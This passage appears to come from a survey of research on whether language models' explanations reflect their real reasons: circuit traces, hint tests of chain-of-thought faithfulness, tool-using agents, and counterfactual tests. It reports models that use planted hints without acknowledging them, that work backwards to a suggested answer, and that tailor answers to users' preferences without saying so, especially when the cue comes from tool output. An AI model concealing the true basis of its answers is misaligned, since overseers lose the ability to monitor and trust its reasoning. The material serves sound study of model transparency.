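A model's written steps sometimes match the traced ones. When Claude computed the square root of 0.64, its written reasoning was faithful, and the trace contained the intermediate step of computing the square root of 64. For the cosine of a large number, its written reasoning reported a calculation that did not appear in the trace. When the prompt suggested an answer to a hard problem, the model sometimes worked backwards from that answer, choosing steps that would lead to it.

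Anthropic acknowledges that tracing captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what it shows may come from the tools rather than the model. A step's absence from the trace is therefore weaker evidence than a step that researchers have found and altered. Tracing a prompt of a few dozen words also took several hours of human work, so ordinary users cannot get this kind of how-explanation.

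### Whether the reasoning mentions a hint

Claude described its addition after giving the answer, but many models now write out their reasoning in a *chain of thought* before answering. This text may not give the actual reason for the answer, even though it comes first. Researchers test whether it does by planting a hint in the question and checking whether the model mentions using it in its reasoning.

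*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added features favouring a particular answer to their prompts, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. The features changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their reasoning. In 2025, a team at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

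Young applied versions of the same six hints to 12 *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then again with each hint. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong option. If the model switched to that option, Young counted the hint as an influence and calculated

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers.

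The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation. QwQ and OLMo 3.1 both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%.

The rate depended heavily on the hint and on how the reasoning was judged. Young's main judge was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4. A second procedure searched for telltale phrases and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. The table leaves out the sixth hint, which moved the wrong option to the top of the list and rarely changed an answer.

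| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, main judge | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt give this as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
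| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The judges disagreed most about the hint that gave a professor's opinion. The phrase search accepted any reasoning that mentioned the opinion, while the main judge checked whether the reasoning depended on it. Many models probably mentioned the opinion but argued for the answer on other grounds, without disclosing that the hint had influenced them.

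This also makes rates from different studies hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The gap is not evidence that models' reasoning became more faithful between 2025 and 2026.

Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words such as "professor". About 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained such words, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but the prompt asked for exactly one answer, so a model that gave only a letter may have been following instructions rather than concealing its reasons. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

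A model can also switch to the hinted option for reasons unrelated to the hint, since there are only three others to switch to. *CRoS* (2026), which trains models to reason more faithfully, uses a stricter version of the test. It includes only questions the model first answered correctly, and it makes them open-ended instead of multiple choice, so the model is unlikely to give the hinted wrong answer by chance.

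Even a well-designed hint test may count an omission as an error. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Whether the hint belongs in an explanation depends on the question being answered. The researchers are in effect asking a contrastive question, why the model chose this option rather than the one it chose without the hint. The hint is the difference between the two runs, so it belongs in the answer to that question. But the model was asked only the exam question and had no record of the other run.

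The omission is still serious for someone who monitors models for improper influences, because that person is asking the contrastive question, but it matters much less to a student who wants to know why an answer is correct.

### Agents that use tools

Many language models now work as *agents*, which search files, read emails and take actions as well as answer questions. Content in a retrieved document can then influence them as easily as content in the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues …*, tested whether models report both kinds of influence equally.

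The study gave 15 open-weight models 5,000 prompts containing a clue to the user's preferences, such as whether the user was liberal or conservative. One scenario was about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The same clue, word for word, appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The clue was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it.

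When an answer matched the preference, the researchers checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. Mentioning the preference did not count. All 15 models stated this decision more often when the clue came from the user than from a tool, and more often for summaries than for raw material.

To see how often tailoring would go unreported, Gema and colleagues calculated

U = F(1 − V),

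where F is the share of answers that match the preference and V is the share of those whose reasoning states the decision. If half the answers match and 60% of those report it, U is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. For every model, U was higher when the clue came from a tool, by between 3 and 21 percentage points.

Some of the matching answers may not have been tailored to the clues. The clues came in opposite pairs, so a model that ignored them and always took the same side would match half of them. Averaged over the models, answers matched the clue between 43% and 58% of the time. The researchers reduced this problem by counting only cases where the model took no firm position without the clue, but they did not establish that the clue caused each answer. If models used the clues from tools less, there would have been less tailoring to report.

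Asking for better explanations had mixed results. When models were told to name the source of each relevant piece of information and say how it had shaped the answer, the gap in unreported tailoring between clues from the user and clues from a tool shrank for seven models and grew for four. For four of the seven, the gap shrank partly because they left more tailoring unreported when the clue came from the user.

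A model's written reasoning can mention all the right facts without affecting its action. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when information flows from the prompt through the written reasoning to the answer, and unfaithful when information also flows directly from the prompt to the answer. Researchers can look for this direct path by replacing the reasoning, much as others edited the text of driving models.

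*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested the effect of swapping the written reasoning of two agents that had to decide whether to move a file. The history they read stated that the file was either locked or unlocked. When the reasoning fitted the history, neither agent ever moved a locked file. When the history for the locked file was paired with the reasoning from the unlocked version, one agent moved the file in 43 of 114 cases and the other in 41 of 104. The written reasoning therefore affected these agents' actions, even when it contradicted the history.

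An agent can also reason correctly and then draw the wrong conclusion. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, studied agents playing poker and looked separately at whether the stated decision followed from the reasoning and whether the action matched the stated decision. The decision would not follow from the reasoning if, for example, an agent wrote that it should stay in the hand if its chance of winning was above 30%, estimated the chance at 40%, and then decided to fold.

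Errors of this kind made up about a third of the interpretable errors by one agent, a Claude Haiku model. When it misapplied its own rule, it erred on the side of caution 99.5% of the time. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut such cases from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions, so the agent could follow the rule but often acted more cautiously than the rule required. Its stated reasoning would be a poor why-explanation for those decisions, because it leaves out the caution that determined them.

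Another approach is to explain an action from the record of what the agent has read and done, rather than by asking the agent. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this record to identify first the events and then the individual sentences that led to an action. In their tests, the method reliably found the decisive ones, including in cases where something in the agent's memory had biased the agent.

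### Predicting answers to related questions

A good why-explanation should also help a reader predict what the model will do next. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) called this property *counterfactual simulatability* and tested explanations for it.

In their example, someone asks GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. GPT-4 says yes and explains that most people in Morocco are Muslim and that pork is not commonly eaten there. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find too, but it says the opposite. The explanation is sensible and factually sound, yet it misleads the reader about how GPT-4 answers a related question.

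The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model writes related questions that the explanation might settle.
3. People work out from the explanation how the model would answer each one, and set aside any that it does not settle.
4. The model answers the remaining questions, and the researchers calculate the share of answers that people inferred correctly.

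On yes-or-no questions that required several facts, this share was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Whether the model wrote its explanation before or after the answer made no clear difference. To check the method, the researchers made models defend the answer they had not chosen. The share fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the test can detect bad explanations.

People's plausibility ratings for the explanations had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how well the explanations predicted the model's answers. Training models to give explanations people approve of may therefore do little to make the explanations more faithful.

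The figure of about 80% is hard to interpret unless we know how well people would have done without the explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) added this comparison in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, descriptions of people from real datasets and asked questions such as whether a patient had heart disease. The related cases came from the same datasets and differed in at most two features, such as age. Five language models predicted the answers to the related cases, first without the explanation and then with it.

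The researchers measured the benefit as

gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

where A₀ is the accuracy without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains between 11% and 37%.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the related case wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. The pedestrians' sex had changed its decision, but its explanation had cited only a principle that applied equally to both cases.

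Unlike this example, the wider results mostly don't suggest that models hide socially sensitive reasons. When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the related case changed a person's education or occupation, but not if it changed their race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly have trouble describing how they use the features most relevant to the task.

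All the predictors in this study were language models, and explanations may help them more or less than they help people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested people and language models with and without explanations, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

### The smallest change that would flip the answer

People can also ask a model for a counterfactual explanation. Suppose a model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a blood pressure of 135 has a high risk of heart disease. A doctor asks what would have changed the prediction, and the model replies that it would have predicted a low risk if the man's blood pressure had been 110. The doctor can check this by entering the same case with a blood pressure of 110 in a new conversation.

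*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) asked models to reverse the sentiment of a review paragraph with as few edits as possible, then had the same model classify the edited version. Flipping the answer is a weak test, though, because an extreme change will usually flip it. It may be true that the man's risk would be low if he were 20 and in perfect health, but that reveals little about what the model responds to.

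Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, therefore measured how close each answer came to the smallest change that would work. They built three small datasets containing every possible combination of a few features. One combined 80 ages with 24 levels of education to make 1,920 imaginary people, and the task was to predict whether each earned more than $50,000. Because a model had classified every person, the researchers knew exactly where its predictions changed.

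They tested seven models. These are the results for OpenAI's o3, with figures for income, house prices and heart disease in that order.

| Request | Changes that flipped the answer | Average overshoot, as a share of the dataset's full range | Exactly the smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change that flips the answer | 100% in all three | 16%, 42%, 50% | 4%, 0%, 0% |
| The smallest change that flips the answer | About 40% | 2%, 1%, 2% | 26%, 24%, 18% |

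When o3 could make any change, it often made an extreme one. To raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time, which had five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. When it had to make the smallest change, it usually changed too little to alter the answer. The other models showed the same trade-off. On the income task, the average share of changes that altered the answer fell from 97% to 36% when the researchers asked for the smallest change.

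Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures. Poor arithmetic cannot explain them, because o3 picked the closest of four cases correctly in all 1,000 trials. Inconsistent answers cannot explain them either, because when the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed changes failed with every wording.

They then read 30 of the reasoning texts that a DeepSeek-R1 model wrote while looking for the smallest change. The texts calculated distances correctly but did not consider how the model itself would classify the changed case. They often referred to the classifier as if it were another system. Instructing the model to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The researchers point out that standard training does not reward a model for predicting what it would do in another conversation.

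In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from two families to change their own classifications of film reviews and short descriptions by making minimal edits to the text. Model size made a large difference to how often the edits worked. On the reviews, the smallest Llama model's edits succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 89% for the largest.

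The edits generally stayed close to the original text, but the researchers could not tell whether smaller ones would have worked, because free text allows too many possible edits to try them all. In one of their examples, a model changes "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" to "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". This flips the classification, but a reader cannot tell which of the three criticisms mattered.

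Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the model to first list the words responsible for its classification, and then change only those. The edits became more likely to fall on words that people had marked as important. The paper reports that the edits also became less likely to flip the answer, but in its own figures the flip rate was higher than with the plain request in 11 of 20 comparisons. The flip rate did fall on both tasks for the three largest Qwen models. For those models, the extra step made the explanations look more reasonable but also made them less accurate.

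A bank that used a language model to assess applicants would therefore do better to find counterfactuals with a search program than to ask the language model for them. Wachter and colleagues proposed this kind of search for other models.

### What the tests assume

Hint tests, prediction tests and requests for counterfactuals all check explanations in the same way. A model's explanation of one answer implies something about how it would respond to a different input, so researchers change the input and see whether the implication holds.

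| Test | Change to the input | What the explanation implies |
|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | Remove the hint | If the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the answer stays the same |
| Prediction | Ask a related question | The model gives the answer that a reader would infer |
| Self-generated counterfactual | Make the change that the model proposed | The answer flips |

This logic can expose false why-explanations and counterfactuals, but it is much weaker for how-explanations. Someone who believed that Claude adds by carrying the 1 would correctly predict its answer to every sum it gets right, so they could find the mistake only by looking inside the model.

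The results also depend on which inputs the researchers choose. Some earlier tests inserted random words or had a language model rewrite the case. When Mayne and colleagues (2026) applied one such method to descriptions of breast cancer patients, the altered descriptions were medically inconsistent, and a model's response to an impossible case is weak evidence of how it responds to real patients.

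A related question can also be too different from the original to test the explanation. Suppose a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. To predict whether the model would say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a reader has to know what weight it would give for the bill. A wrong prediction could be due to the reader not knowing this, rather than to a fault in the explanation.

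A language model may also change both its answer and its explanation from one run to the next. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests are unsuitable for self-explanations partly because they treat a single output as definitive. Mayne and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect of this variation by running two models repeatedly. Even a perfect predictor could have achieved a gain of only 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were about 35%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

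Mayne and colleagues also object that hint tests stop working as models improve, because a model that ignores hints has no influence to report. The models in Young's study were still influenced by hints, switching to the hinted option in 20% to 45% of runs on average. But the models that are hardest to mislead provide the fewest cases to study, and those cases may be unusual.

### What a model can report about itself

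An explanation might help a reader predict a model's behavior just because it contains sensible reasoning that most models would follow, without drawing on any knowledge the model has of itself. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
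|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations were more useful for prediction than another model's, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have *privileged access* to information about themselves. But the advantage was small, since another model's explanation provided about nine tenths of the benefit. Most of the predictive value therefore came from reasoning the models share.

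The substitute explainers also knew nothing about the model except that it had given the same answer as they had. An outsider who had studied hundreds of the model's earlier answers might explain it better than it explains itself. The comparison shows that self-explanations contain something extra, but outside observation might be able to supply it too.

Training may increase what models can report. Self-explanations are hard to test because researchers rarely know a model's true reasons. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by first training language models to make choices that gave particular weights to different attributes. For instance, a model might learn to give a flat's rent twice as much weight as its size. The researchers then asked the models to state their weights and compared the answers with the weights they had learned.

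The models reported these weights accurately, and further training in explaining their choices made the reports more accurate. The improvement carried over to other complex decisions, including ones the models had not learned through this training. This is better evidence of self-knowledge than a reader's successful prediction, because the researchers could compare the stated reasons directly with the real ones. But a set of weights is a why-explanation and doesn't show how the model combined the attributes internally.

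*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether models can learn to describe their internal representations and mechanisms, and whether a model can describe its own better than other models can. A model that could reliably describe its own mechanisms could give users how-explanations, and researchers could check a sample of them against traces like the one for 36 + 59.
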